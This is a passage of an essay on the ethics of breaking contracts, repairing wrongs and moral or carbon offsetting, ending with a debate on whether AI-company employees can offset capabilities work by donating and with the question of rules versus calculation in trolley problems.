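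The example also assumes that damages cover the whole loss. Wilkinson-Ryan notes ample evidence that they usually don't. A buyer who spends $5 finding another widget and $50 on a lawyer is still worse off after a court awards her $10.

### What the seller promised

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objected to how American law treats broken contracts in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007). Morally, someone who makes a promise must keep it unless the other person releases her, and she can't release herself by offering money. American courts usually order someone who breaks a contract to pay damages rather than perform it, and they don't normally punish her for breaking it on purpose. They also expect the victim to limit the loss by looking for a substitute, although someone who breaks an ordinary promise could hardly tell her friend to find someone else to do what she promised.

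Shiffrin thought the law should not make it harder for people to be decent, though she didn't think courts should enforce every moral duty. If judges justify a rule by saying it encourages profitable breaches, they ask citizens to accept a reason that anyone who takes promises seriously would have to reject.

Daniel Markovits and Alan Schwartz defended the law in *The Myth of Efficient Breach* (2011). They argued that the seller in a commercial contract typically promises either to deliver the goods or to pay the buyer what delivery would have been worth to her. If so, a seller who pays has kept his promise. The buyer gets a lower price in return for giving him the choice.

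Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone will offer $150 for the widget before delivery. A seller who is free to accept would pay $10 in damages and keep $140, which is $40 more than the contract price. The freedom to switch is therefore worth $4 to him on average. If sellers compete, they will charge about $100 for a widget when they are free to switch and $104 when they guarantee delivery. A buyer who chooses the $100 contract has already received her share of the gain through the lower price, so she has little reason to complain when the seller switches.

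This is a good reply, but it concedes a lot to Shiffrin. Markovits and Schwartz claim that the seller made a different promise, so they don't need to claim that paying makes it acceptable to break one. The disagreement therefore depends largely on what people think they are promising when they sign contracts, which probably depends on who they are.

Wilkinson-Ryan's *Legal Promise and Psychological Contract* (2012) describes some evidence that businesspeople think as Markovits and Schwartz suggest. In 1963 the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed businessmen and lawyers in Wisconsin. One lawyer said his clients objected when he called a cancelled order a breach of contract, because they saw nothing wrong with cancelling. But Wilkinson-Ryan also reports that most people don't know the legal rules that apply to their contracts and assume those rules match their own moral views. A homeowner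 who thinks her builder has promised to build the kitchen hasn't agreed to take money instead.

### Breaking a contract that names the price

In *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?* (2010), Wilkinson-Ryan tested whether people are more willing to break a contract that states the damages for breach. She asked people online for the smallest gain that would persuade them to break an imaginary contract. Some read a contract with a liquidated damages clause, which fixes the damages in advance. Others read that "the law of contracts" would determine the damages. The amount was the same in both cases, but people who saw the clause were willing to break the contract for less money.

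The victim would have received the same payment with or without the damages clause, so the size of the payment can't explain the difference. Some participants said that a breach was less of a moral problem when the contract had the clause, because the breach wouldn't surprise the other party. The clause resembles the day-care fine, which may have turned lateness into something parents could buy. But the manager imposed the fine on the parents, whereas both parties agree to a damages clause. The clause therefore more plausibly changed what they owed each other than weakened their sense of duty.

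The result supports Markovits and Schwartz when a contract spells out the choice, and Shiffrin when it doesn't, since people then seem to think they should perform. Depoorter, Freund and Hoeppner (2017), in *The Moral-Hazard Effect of Liquidated Damages*, accept that these clauses reduce moral concern about efficient breach but warn of moral hazard, the usual term for people taking less care to avoid a loss when they won't bear all of it.

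Even when a contract states what happens if someone breaks it, people may still think breaking it is wrong. A typical mortgage states that the lender can take the house if the borrower stops paying. Yet Seiler (2016), in *Do Liquidated Damages Clauses Affect Strategic Mortgage Default Morality?*, cites surveys in which 80 to 90 per cent of the public thought it immoral for borrowers to stop paying when they could afford to continue.

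People lose no money by keeping an imaginary contract, so Wilkinson-Ryan's *Demand for Breach* also used real money. One player could keep all $6 or pass $4 to a partner, which the experimenter tripled to $12. Nearly all the partners had promised to return $6 of the $12. After receiving the money, 43 of them learned that they could spend $10 of it on a trivial task that paid up to $30, which would leave them only $2 to return.

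About 19 per cent were willing to break their promise for an extra $5, 51 per cent for an extra $12 and 72 per cent for an extra $24. The other 28 per cent refused every offer. Everyone who was willing to break their promise for $5 admitted afterwards that they had never intended to keep it. When asked why taking the offer was wrong, 63 per cent strongly agreed that it meant going back on their word, and 37 per cent strongly agreed that it left the other player with less than expected.

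The players who lost out received no compensation, so this was not efficient breach. Wilkinson-Ryan explains that it couldn't have been, because when someone has promised only money, paying full damages is the same as keeping the promise. The game therefore measures how much people will give up to keep their word, but doesn't show whether compensation would have made them feel less guilty about breaking it.

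A second study came closer to testing this. Two hundred people imagined that they had agreed to buy a used car from a dealer for $10,000 and then saw a nearly identical one for less. Some read that they could cancel for free within 24 hours. Others read that they would have to pay the dealer $500 for breaking the contract, but in their version the second car was $500 cheaper, so both groups would save the same amount overall.

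| Total saving | Would cancel free of charge | Would break the contract and pay the dealer $500 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 29% | 25% |
| $500 | 65% | 56% |
| $1,000 | 80% | 67% |
| $2,000 | 82% | 76% |

People who had to pay the dealer to back out were slightly less willing to do so than people who didn't have to pay. If compensation were what made backing out acceptable, they should have been more willing. The difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and it didn't appear when people imagined selling a car. People who had to pay also had more arithmetic to do, which could have affected their answers. But there is no sign in the study that paying the dealer made anyone feel freer to leave, and permission to cancel seems to have mattered at least as much as payment.

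Breaking a contract to make a gain also bothers people more than breaking it to avoid a loss. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman, in *Breach Is For Suckers*, found that victims who feel exploited become angry and want to retaliate, even at a loss to themselves. The standard example of efficient breach, a seller who accepts a better offer, is the kind of breach people mind more.

### What remains of the duty

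The legal philosopher John Gardner rejected the extension of Holmes's view of contracts to torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass. On that view, a company could treat the law on accidents as a list of possible bills. In *Backwards and Forwards with Tort Law* (2005), Gardner points out that a victim who sues must show that the defendant breached an obligation owed to her. Only then does the defendant have a second obligation, to repair the damage. A victim can also ask a court to forbid a tort before it happens, which would be odd if the defendant had only ever had to choose between taking care and paying.

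Gardner accepts that economists can find reasons for this arrangement. It is easier to look for the wrongdoer than for whoever could best prevent the next accident, and victims do much of the enforcement. But he thinks people want repair from those who wrong them because they already have a moral claim to it, one that would hold even if everyone ignored it.

In a later article, *What Is Tort Law For?* (2011), Gardner argued that the obligation to repair comes from the reasons for the original duty, which don't disappear when someone breaks it. If he can no longer do what he should have done, the same reasons require the next best thing. The father who was late can't give the teacher her evening back, but he can apologise and do her a favour on another day. This explains why someone can still owe something after a justified breach. The blizzard gave the hiker a stronger reason to break in,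 but it didn't remove the reasons to leave the owner's furniture alone.

It also explains what is wrong with treating every duty as a choice between performing and paying. Payment is the next best option for someone who can no longer perform. A seller who promised to deliver a widget and still has it can't claim that money is all he has left to offer. But if he promised to deliver or pay, as Markovits and Schwartz think, he may do either.

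Gardner and Lomasky agree that the hiker should pay, but their reasons lead to different answers in other cases. Suppose she breaks into the cabin only to save a stranger. Lomasky's argument suggests that the stranger should pay for the damage, because he benefited from the break-in. On Gardner's account, the hiker should pay, because she broke the window. Perhaps the fairest solution is for her to pay the owner and ask the stranger to pay her back. The owner would have a claim against the person who damaged his property, and the person who benefited would bear the cost.

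Someone with a claim to repair isn't always right to insist on it. In 2002, during a famine in Ethiopia, Nestlé demanded compensation from the country for a subsidiary that an earlier government had nationalised. Gardner thought that Ethiopia might well owe the money, but that Nestlé was mean-spirited to ask for it, because mercy mattered more.

Money repairs a harm best when it can replace what the victim lost. Five hundred dollars will pay for repairs to a dock, and the owner may have no reason to care who does the work. But money can't replace a dead worker, and if the victim lost nothing, there is nothing for it to replace. Lomasky imagines a man who tries to ruin a rival's doughnuts by pouring oat bran into the batter. Health-conscious customers love the doughnuts, and her business booms. She has lost nothing, but she still has good reason to be indignant.

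The philosopher Gerald Gaus, writing in the same collection, explains such cases by distinguishing harms from wrongs. A harm is a loss that a payment can compensate for, while a wrong shows disrespect for the victim, which Gaus thinks no payment can repair. He may be too strict, because a payment that comes with a sincere apology can show that the wrongdoer now takes the victim seriously. But the apology has to go to the victim. A gift to someone else, however much good it did, wouldn't mend the dock or show its owner any respect.

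## Can a good deed elsewhere offset a wrong?

A gift to a stranger doesn't repair the harm done to someone else, but many people think it can sometimes excuse that harm. *The Moral Inefficacy of Carbon Offsetting* (John, Askell and Wilkinson, 2024) describes Nikita, who wants to fly from London to Thailand for a holiday. She worries about the harm her emissions will do, especially to poor people, so she pays a charity to plant trees that will capture at least as much carbon as she emits. Her donation is an offset, a separate good deed meant to make a harmful act permissible.

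Some companies offset the forests they cut down, and some people who eat meat donate to farm animal charities. A parody website once suggested that people who cheat on their partners could offset this by paying someone else to stay faithful. Most people find that absurd but see nothing odd in offsetting deforestation, so anyone who defends carbon offsets has to explain the difference.

### Offsetting a wrong and offsetting blame

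In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster describes Jeff, who used to avoid meat because of the harm its production does to animals. Jeff then worked out that giving $200 to animal charities would prevent as much harm as he would do by eating meat for a year. He would much rather pay than avoid meat, so he now eats it and gives $200 a year more than he otherwise would.

If Jeff's donation offsets the wrongness of eating meat, then eating meat is permissible when he also donates, though it would be wrong on its own. If the donation offsets only the blame, he still does wrong by eating meat, but he is no worse a person overall than if he had neither eaten it nor donated.

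Foerster counts a good deed as a moral offset only if it meets three conditions:

- The bad act still does harm when the person also does the good one. A parent who leaves her daughter at football practice and collects her later has done no harm, so collecting the girl doesn't offset leaving her.
- The person could do the good deed without the bad one. If stepping on a man's foot is the only way to reach five people in danger, the rescue justifies the step but doesn't offset it.
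- The person does the good deed in order to offset the bad one.

The possibility of doing the good deed alone is what makes offsetting suspicious. Jeff could give the $200 and stay a vegetarian.

### Which moral theories allow it

Suppose the meat Jeff eats in a year causes animals 10 units of harm, his donation does them 10 units of good, and we don't count his enjoyment of the meat.

| | Gives nothing extra | Gives $200 |
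|---|---|---|
| Stays a vegetarian | 0 | +10 |
| Eats meat | −10 | 0 |

Jeff thinks he breaks even because eating meat and donating $200 comes to zero, the same as giving up meat and keeping the money. Consequentialists who think people must always do the most good disagree about whether he may eat meat. Possibilists consider everything Jeff could do. His best option, at +10, doesn't include eating meat, so they think eating it is wrong whether or not he donates. Actualists consider what he would actually do. If he would keep the $200 as a vegetarian, giving up meat would leave the animals no better off, so they think he may eat it.

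Actualism makes Jeff's own meanness part of his excuse. A Slate Star Codex reader similarly complained that a traveller who will buy carbon offsets only if he gets his flight is negotiating with himself. John and colleagues add that the excuse works only for someone who is nearly certain that he would not otherwise donate and who can't simply donate now, which is true of few people who offset a flight.

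Foerster considers several other theories. Satisficing consequentialists require people to do enough good rather than the most. A large donation can bring Jeff's total up to the standard if they judge a whole life, but not if they judge each act separately. Rule consequentialists ask which rules would do the most good. If everyone obeyed perfectly, a rule to give up meat and donate would do more good than a rule that allowed offsets. But people may be more willing to obey the rule that allows offsets because it is easier, and then it could do more good.

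For a follower of Kant, helping one person doesn't change how the helper has treated another. Kant did think people need to help others only some of the time, so someone who has just helped Gail may be free not to help Ben. This looks a little like offsetting, but helping Gail can't excuse harming Ben on purpose.

Foerster thinks Jeff can offset blame even if he can't offset the wrong, provided he has the right motive. According to the philosopher Julia Markovits, people deserve praise for an act to the extent that they do it for the reasons that make it right. Jeff's donation is good because it helps animals, so he earns praise that could cancel the blame only if he gives at least partly out of concern for them, and not just to keep his own record clean. Foerster's example of a big enough deed is giving a kidney to a stranger. Even 5 per cent of the usual praise for that would probably outweigh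 the blame for eating meat.

Foerster also suggests a more modest use of Jeff's calculation, which he calls moral triaging. Suppose Jeff knows he will give up after ten hours of moral effort a week. One duty has a moral importance of 11 and takes ten hours, while two others each have an importance of 10 and take five hours. He should start with the two shorter ones, because he'll achieve 20 instead of 11. Jeff can put the donation ahead of vegetarianism for the same reason, but this doesn't make eating meat permissible.

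### If he can do both, why stop there?

If Jeff should do both, how much more should he do? Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, have argued about this. *Ethical offsetting is antithetical to EA*, a post on their forum, objects that people choose arbitrarily what to offset. Someone who buys milk from a badly treated cow could help that cow, cows in general, all farm animals, or whoever a dollar would help most. The post also argues that the best charity is often not the one that offsets the harm, and that people who offset focus on the harm they cause and overlook suffering that nobody caused.

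Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, replied that hardly anyone gives away everything. A person who has pledged 10 per cent of his income to effective charities can do as he likes with the rest, and the $5 he spends on offsetting meat might otherwise have gone on ice cream. Alexander also thought offsets help people see how much harm their actions do. Someone who feels guilty about hot showers may stop worrying when he learns that a hundredth of a cent would offset one.

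This is a good defence of giving the $5, but it doesn't show that the $5 makes eating meat permissible. If Jeff owes it to animals not to eat them, his freedom to spend his own money as he likes doesn't release him from that duty.

### Four things to do about a falling brick

John and colleagues sort offsets by who benefits. In their example, Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot and then does something to make up for it.

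| Type of offset | What Hiroki does | Does it help Gemma? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevention | He catches the brick before it lands | Yes, she is never hurt |
| Compensation | The brick breaks her foot, and he pays her hospital bill and helps around the house | Yes, but only after the harm |
| Non-compensatory, on target | He gives money to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet | No, but it spares others a similar injury |
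| Non-compensatory, off target | He gives money to UNICEF, the children's charity | No, and it spares others a different kind of harm |

If Hiroki is certain to catch the brick, most people will think he has done nothing wrong. He owes Gemma payment of her bill, but as with other compensation, paying it doesn't make breaking her foot permissible. The donations do even less for her. The philosopher Victor Tadros allows one narrow exception. If Hiroki could help someone else's victim more easily, and the person who hurt that victim could help Gemma more easily, the two wrongdoers might have to help each other's victims, so Gemma would still get her help.

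On-target donations seem more fitting than off-target ones, though it is hard to say why preventing a similar injury should matter more than preventing a worse one. John and colleagues suggest that people who cause a certain kind of harm have a duty to show that they oppose it, which they can do by donating to prevent the same kind of harm. This would explain why Hiroki should choose the bricklayers, but it would not make dropping the brick acceptable.

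### Why a flight might resemble arson

Marvin enjoys setting fires. He burns down a house with a family of six inside, then gives a large sum to a group that improves fire safety in poor countries, which prevents at least as many deaths as he caused. Nobody thinks the gift makes the arson permissible. The donation addresses the same kind of harm as the arson, but it helps none of his victims.

Several philosophers have thought that Nikita's trees are more like catching the brick. John Broome wrote in 2012 that people who offset all their emissions do no harm by them, and William MacAskill said much the same. They would be right if the harm depended only on how much carbon dioxide was in the air at some later date. But Broome later pointed out that weather is chaotic, so a small change in one place can lead to completely different weather around the world a few weeks later. The meteorologist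 Edward Lorenz estimated that small errors in large-scale weather patterns tend to double in about three days. At that rate, a difference grows about a thousandfold in a month.

So if Nikita's plane emits carbon over Asia in May and her trees absorb it in the Congo in June, the second change doesn't undo the first. Decades later, storms, heatwaves and droughts will happen at different times and places than if she had stayed at home, so different people will die. On this view Nikita has harmed some people and helped others, as Marvin did. John and colleagues make an exception for offsets that stop the carbon before it reaches the atmosphere, such as a filter on a factory's own chimney.

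John and colleagues argue that people can do harm through causes nobody can trace, even if it seems strange to blame Nikita for a cyclone. They imagine a machine too complicated for anyone to understand, with a button that kills a random person in a nearby town. Whoever presses the button has harmed that person. If such causes never counted as harm, nobody would do any harm by emitting carbon, and there would be nothing to offset.

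A manuscript of their paper estimates that Nikita's return flight will cause 0.0009 deaths this century, but its inputs give a higher figure. The trip is 19,063 kilometres, and a passenger is responsible for a tonne of carbon dioxide every 3,077 kilometres, or 6.2 tonnes in total. At 0.000226 deaths a tonne, that is 0.0014 deaths, or about one death for every 700 such trips. The correction somewhat raises the flight's expected harm but doesn't affect the argument.

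### From a broken arm to arson

Someone might accept that Nikita's donation resembles Marvin's and still think hers succeeds because a flight is so much less serious than arson. John and colleagues try to rule this out with a proof that the following five principles can't all be true:

- Minimal offsetting: there is at least one wrong act that a person can make permissible with a donation like Hiroki's to the bricklayers.
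- No extreme offsets: there is at least one wrong act that no donation can make permissible.
- Non-arbitrariness: if a person can offset one act, she can also offset an act that is only negligibly worse, perhaps with a bigger donation.
- Transitivity: if one act is at least as wrong as another, and that act is at least as wrong as a third, then the first is at least as wrong as the third.
- Density: between any two acts that clearly differ in how wrong they are, there is a possible act that falls in between.

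The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that giving $10,000 to a workplace safety group offsets breaking a colleague's arm.
2. By density and transitivity, we can line up possible acts from the broken arm to the burning house, each worse than the last by a tiny amount.
3. By non-arbitrariness, if someone can offset the broken arm, she can offset the next act in the line, and then the one after that.
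4. The line ends with Marvin's arson, so a large enough donation would make the arson permissible, which contradicts the principle of no extreme offsets.

John and colleagues think the solution with the fewest drawbacks is to give up minimal offsetting. Nikita shouldn't have flown, but once she has, she ought to pay for the trees. They suspect that people confuse these two judgements and take her duty to donate as a sign that she did nothing wrong.

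Someone who wants to defend carbon offsets could instead deny density and say there is a gap between murder and lesser wrongs. John and colleagues reply with a series of otherwise harmless acts, each with a slightly higher chance of killing someone, from almost zero to certainty. Unless some tiny increase in the chance suddenly makes an act far worse, these acts fill the gap.

Non-arbitrariness is easier to doubt. John and colleagues find it incredible that $10,000 could make up for breaking an arm when millions couldn't make up for breaking it very slightly more brutally. But a theory can deny non-arbitrariness without claiming that two nearly identical acts differ greatly in how wrong they are. Suppose donations can cancel only a limited amount of wrongness, say 100 units. If breaking the arm counts as 100 units, a big enough donation cancels all of it. If the more brutal break counts as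 101, one unit remains, so the act is still slightly wrong. If the arson counts as a million, the donation cancels almost none of it.

Defenders of limited offsetting would have to explain why there is a limit and where it lies, as defenders of the threshold view of constraints must. They can also reply in the same way, that the boundary is vague. John and colleagues are not well placed to object, since they think a wrong act can become permissible when it saves enough people. So the proof gives a strong reason to think that offsetting has limits, but a weaker reason to think that it never works.

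### Shaking the lottery bag

Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, defend some carbon offsets by looking at risk instead of harm. They imagine a lottery that decides which person will suffer some harm. Somebody shakes the bag of numbers just before the draw. If there are 100 people, there is a 99 per cent chance that the shake changes who loses. But each person's chance of losing is 1 per cent both before and after the shake, so shaking the bag puts no one at greater risk.

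They compare three people whose neighbours downstream drink from the river:

- Peg goes rowing and adds no toxin to the water, though her oars move the existing toxin around.
- Meg takes out a motor boat, which adds toxin, and runs an extractor that removes the same amount from the same river.
- Greg takes out a motor boat on the same river as Meg but runs his extractor in a different one.

Peg and Meg may change who falls ill, but neither increases anyone's risk of illness. Greg makes people on one river safer and people on another less safe, and he has no good answer to those he has made less safe. Barry and Cullity put the moral problem of climate change as a question from its likely victims: "Why are you adding to global warming, when it risks harming us severely?" (quoted in The Conversation's *Big business greenwash or a climate saviour?*). Meg can answer that she isn't adding to the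 risk.

The philosopher Orri Stefánsson objects that people who emit and offset are like Greg, because duties of justice are owed to particular people, and the people the emissions harm are probably not the people the trees save. Barry and Cullity agree that different people will end up suffering. But anyone can say in advance who is in more danger on Greg's first river, while nobody can predict whom Nikita's flight will endanger, because the same chaos that makes her trees help the wrong people also makes the effects on particular people impossible to predict. Pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing also changes the timing of many journeys, and so probably changes who will have an accident, but few people think that is unjust.

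Barry and Cullity concede that trees take time to grow, so an offset usually leaves more carbon in the air for a while. Broome estimated that a lifetime of emissions shortens other people's lives by about six months in total, assuming the carbon stays in the air for over a thousand years. If the offsets lag by a year, about a thousandth of that harm remains, or about four hours. Barry and Cullity calculate that 50 years of driving in the United States takes about 80 hours of life from young pedestrians, and people accept that for convenience.

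All this assumes that the offset really removes the carbon. Mintz-Woo suggests that most objections to offsets are factual, such as whether the trees would have been there anyway and whether they will stay standing. Barry and Cullity claim only that offsetting can cancel the risk, not that it usually does. They defend only offsets that take carbon out of the air, and don't think Nikita's donation would work in the same way if it paid someone else not to emit. In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks*, the philosopher Brian Berkey is sceptical of this distinction. People downstream, at least, are just as safe if Meg pays a neighbour to leave his motor boat at home as if she runs her extractor.

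John and colleagues offer a counterexample to the whole approach. Carolina is a mercenary whom a repressive government has sent to kill civilians. She fires several shots high into the air, calculating that the bullets will fall on a crowd and kill some of the people in it. Then she regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, where somebody will put it on. Suppose the vest lowers each person's risk by as much as the bullets raised it. Like Nikita, Carolina has left everyone's risk unchanged, yet she has plainly done wrong.

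The example shows that keeping everyone's risk the same isn't always enough, which Barry and Cullity accept. It is less clear that the example counts against Nikita. Carolina fires in order to kill people, whereas Nikita would be delighted if her flight hurt nobody. Without that intention, Carolina's case becomes much like Meg's, and most people would let Meg go boating. Elson also argues in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* that moving climate harms from some people to others need not be unjust.

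Stefánsson asks whether Nikita, even if her offset is perfect, should instead holiday nearer home and spend the money she would have paid for trees on people who need it more. Barry and Cullity admit that their argument does not answer this.

### The price of a murder

In *Ethics Offsets* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), Scott Alexander thought simple cases, such as offsetting a flight's emissions, were obviously fine, but he was less sure about meat. He had seen estimates that $10 to $50 of advertising would persuade one person to be a vegetarian for a year. Eating meat was worth more than $1,000 a year to him, so he could spend $1,000 on advertisements, convert between 20 and 100 people, and go on eating it. He worried that this couldn't work if everyone did it, because nobody would be left to convert. But he reasoned that the advertisements would stop working long before then, so anyone who had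 promised to offset only while confident of converting at least two people would have to give up meat. He concluded that the scheme was "weird but ethical."

Alexander then extended the same reasoning to murder. At the time, he put the cost of saving a life through global health charities at about $3,340. He imagined a millionaire who multiplies that by 100 to be safe, gives away $334,000, and kills a man he dislikes. The millionaire also donates more to make up for the police's wasted time and the neighbours' fear. The best objection Alexander could find was that the murder crosses a line everyone relies on, and that less careful people might follow the millionaire's example. This didn't satisfy him, because the millionaire could keep the murder secret.

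Two years later, Slate Star Codex's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017) gave a different answer. Axiology is the study of which states of the world are better than others. Alexander treated morality as a set of workable rules that let people live together and trust each other, and he concluded that people can offset damage to the world but can't offset breaking a moral rule. Emitting carbon makes the world worse without breaking a rule that people count on, while murder makes the world worse and also breaks such a rule.

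Askell had argued that people can at best offset trivial wrongs, but Alexander did not draw the line by seriousness. He saw no problem with a power plant that emits a million tonnes of carbon a year if its owner prevents 1.1 million tonnes elsewhere. But he would object to someone who spat in a stranger's face and paid to prevent another spitting, though spitting is far less serious than the emissions. He made exceptions for extreme cases, such as a murder that cured cancer forever.

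This matches most people's reactions better than a limit based on seriousness. Suppose a man fires a gun over a wall for fun, with a 0.0014 chance of killing somebody. His shot is as dangerous as Nikita's flight, but hardly anyone would let him offset it. The weakness of Alexander's answer is that it depends on which rules a community already has. He thought eating meat could be offset partly because there are no bonds of trust between people and animals. By that reasoning, a town with no rule against poisoning foreigners could poison them and offset it. Climate victims are mostly strangers or not yet born, so the lack of a rule against emissions may only show that they had no say in the rules.

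### Eggs without the hens

Many of these difficulties arise because the donor harms some individuals and helps others. In *Demand offsetting*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposes a scheme that would prevent this by cancelling the harm before it reaches anyone. He wanted to avoid eggs from factory farms but found it hard because so many ordinary foods contain them.

Under Christiano's scheme, a farmer who treats hens very well sells their eggs on the ordinary wholesale market at the ordinary price. An inspector checks the farm and gives the farmer one certificate for each egg sold, and the farmer sells the certificates to cover the extra cost. Whenever Christiano eats an ordinary egg, he buys a certificate. Eating the egg raises demand by one, which would otherwise lead a factory farm to produce one more. But the certificate pays for one extra humane egg on the same market, so factory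 farms have no reason to produce more.

He estimated that ordinary eggs cost about $2 a dozen and humane ones about $6, a difference of 33 cents an egg. He would pay 50 cents an egg to be safe. A croissant contains about a sixteenth of an egg, so offsetting one would cost him about 3 cents.

Jeff's $200 helps some animals after others have suffered for his dinner. If Christiano's scheme works, no hen suffers because of the buyer. By Foerster's conditions it isn't a moral offset, since the egg does no harm once he has bought the certificate, just as leaving a child at football practice does no harm if her mother collects her. *Offsetting Harm* (Deigan 2021) groups carbon emissions with demand for factory-farmed food as processes that do more or less harm depending on how people contribute to them. Demand is easier to cancel, because an extra egg can fill an extra order before anybody builds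 another cage. But the scheme fails if the farmer would have sold the same humane eggs without the certificates, which is also the usual worry about planting trees to offset emissions.

### Donating from an AI salary

In the 2026 forum thread where Ngo criticised economic reasoning, people who worry about AI were arguing about whether employees of AI companies could offset their work. A safety researcher at OpenAI had proposed a pledge for safety staff at the leading companies. Signers would promise not to work on making AI systems more capable, and to take on a project, even one the company called safety work, only if they thought its overall effect was good. They would also promise to resist the pull of promotion. Another participant suggested that employees instead pledge part of their pay to safety causes, to make up for the harm of speeding up AI.

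This participant asked what share of a salary someone would have to donate to break even, and offered guesses from 1 per cent to over 200 per cent. One person replied with a guess of about 100 per cent on average, with large differences between people. They assumed that a unit of safety work does 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities work does harm, but that safety work is hard to buy. If a donated dollar bought as much safety work as a dollar of salary buys capabilities work, donating 5 per cent would be enough. The 100 per cent figure requires a donated dollar to buy only a twentieth as much. Nobody gave evidence for either ratio, and a small change in either would change the answer a lot.

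The case for a flat 10 per cent didn't depend on the donations fully offsetting the harm. The participant who suggested it thought that companies spend about $1,000 on capabilities for every $1 spent by anyone on safety, and that the ratio would fall to about 10 to 1 if all employees gave 10 per cent. This requires nearly all of the $1,000 to go on pay. If pay were a fifth of it, employees would give $20 and the ratio would be about 48 to 1, which would still be a very large increase in spending on safety.

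Ngo asked people to imagine a legal system that let them offset murder. One participant replied that few people think AI capabilities work is as bad as murder, and that society already lets companies pay taxes or buy licences for pollution and noise. Another participant objected that nothing could offset creating something that ends the world.

That is clearly true after the event, since nobody would be left to benefit. It is less clear for someone who slightly raises the chance of it. Suppose an engineer's work adds one in a billion to the risk that AI kills all eight billion people, or eight expected deaths. Saving eight lives at Alexander's old figure of $3,340 per life would cost under $27,000. Few people would accept that donation as an offset, partly because the calculation leaves out everyone who would have lived later, and partly because the people saved from malaria would still face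 the added risk from AI. But if her donation instead lowered the risk from AI by one in a billion, she would be in Meg's position, because everyone would be as safe as before.

The main difficulty is finding a donation that offsets the harm. One participant argued that safety staff who give to AI safety groups are putting more resources into the strategy they already follow. Suppose an employee joined a company because she thinks safety research there reduces the danger. If she is right, her job did good and there may be nothing to offset. If she is wrong, and such research mostly helps companies build powerful systems faster, then a gift to similar research adds to the harm she meant to offset. She would do better to support people whose work would be useful if she turned out to be wrong, such as those campaigning to slow AI down. Others pointed out that "safety causes" is such a loose term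 that a donor could meet the pledge by funding work that speeds AI up.

Participants also asked what the pledge was for. The original version would make it easier for signers to refuse harmful projects and would show outsiders that they could be trusted to do so. An employee who plans to donate, however, has a new reason to accept such projects, because a promotion would let her give more. One participant said that only a promise to get rid of nearly everything above about $100,000 a year would make it much easier to resist pressure at work. The money should go to a random, ineffective charity, the participant said, because an employee giving to a cause she admired would still want to earn as much as possible and do whatever the company asked. The point about motives is perceptive, but the proposal would waste money that could have helped someone.

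### One act with two effects

Some of the work participants discussed didn't involve offsetting. One participant cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems to give the kind of answers people prefer. Researchers presented it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful and sped up the race between companies. The researcher who proposed the original pledge said the pledge would have ruled out working directly on improving the method.

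In an earlier discussion, a safety researcher objected to calling this kind of trade-off an offset, because nobody can choose only some of the consequences of a single piece of research. Foerster makes the same distinction with the condition that the good deed must be possible without the bad one. If a technique makes a system both safer and more capable, the researcher must ask whether the whole result is worth it, much as the rescuer asks whether five lives are worth a sore foot. A capabilities engineer who donates to safety could donate without doing her engineering work, so the good her money does is no reason to do the work.

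Her salary complicates this, because she may have the money to give only because of the job. Suppose the AI company pays her $500,000 and she could earn $200,000 elsewhere. She could give away $50,000 in either job, so that gift can't count in favour of the AI job. But she could give away $350,000 only in the AI job. John and colleagues doubt that such cases are offsetting, and think they may be better described as choosing the lesser evil. She then has to show that the job and the gift together do more good than any other job she could take, which is much harder than showing that the gift makes up for the job's harm.

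## Do people who calculate act better than people who follow rules?

The engineer at the AI company has to guess at unknown numbers to decide whether her job and her donations together do more good than any other job would, and she probably wants the answer to be yes. She might do better to follow a simple rule, such as refusing any work she thinks is harmful.

### A closed world and an open one

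In 2010 the psychologists Will Bennis, Douglas Medin and Daniel Bartels argued in Perspectives on Psychological Science that researchers had been unfair to moral rules. In many experiments, participants must either follow a rule or save more lives, and researchers treat those who follow the rule as having made a mistake. Bennis and his colleagues thought that this verdict rests on closed-world assumptions, which amount to assuming that everything relevant to the decision is already known:

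- The person knows every option.
- She knows what each option will lead to, or at least the odds.
- She knows which values matter and can compare them on one scale.
- Nothing outside the description of the problem bears on the choice.

Calculation has a clear advantage over rules, they argued, only where these assumptions are true.

The best-known problem of this kind involves a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. The participant imagines standing on a footbridge beside a stranger. She can save the five only by pushing him onto the track, where he will stop the trolley and die. Most people say they wouldn't push him, though most say they would pull a switch that sent the trolley down a side track where it would kill one person. The participant has only two options, knows the outcome of each, and has nothing to count except lives.

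Someone on a real bridge knows much less. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the five will get out of the way, and a 1 in 10 chance that the man beside her would stop the trolley if she pushed him. Pushing him would save 0.25 lives on average (5 × 0.5 × 0.1) and would almost certainly kill him. She could also shout, which the experimenter ruled out. A rule against pushing people off bridges gives a better result here than weighing five lives against one, and she can follow it in the second or two she has.

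### Putting the rules into the analysis

But estimating those odds is a calculation too. Max Bazerman and Joshua Greene made a similar argument in *In Favor of Clear Thinking* (2010), which appeared in the same issue. They complained that Bennis and his colleagues had attacked a straw man, because modern decision analysts can look beyond narrow, measurable outcomes to include fairness, the precedent an act sets and the value of keeping to a moral rule.

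Bennis, Medin and Bartels replied in *Perspectives on the Ecology of Decision Modes* that this creates a dilemma. If analysts keep the footbridge problem closed, they often predict people's choices wrongly. If they add a cost for breaking a rule whenever somebody refuses to push, their theory fits any choice and so explains very little. This seriously weakens cost-benefit reasoning as a theory of how people choose, but it does less damage to cost-benefit reasoning as a way of choosing, because an analyst can decide what a rule is worth before she sees the result. Her difficulty is finding the right figure, as with the penalty for framing an innocent man.

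Bazerman and Greene also suspected that people who refuse to push the stranger let their emotions override what they really prefer. They cited brain scans that showed more emotional processing in the footbridge version, and studies in which patients with damage to emotional regions were much more willing to save the larger number of people. Bennis and colleagues have the stronger argument here. They asked how anyone can know what people really prefer if the people themselves don't think they chose wrongly. They added that patients with similar damage can often still weigh costs and benefits, yet make disastrous decisions in their own lives.

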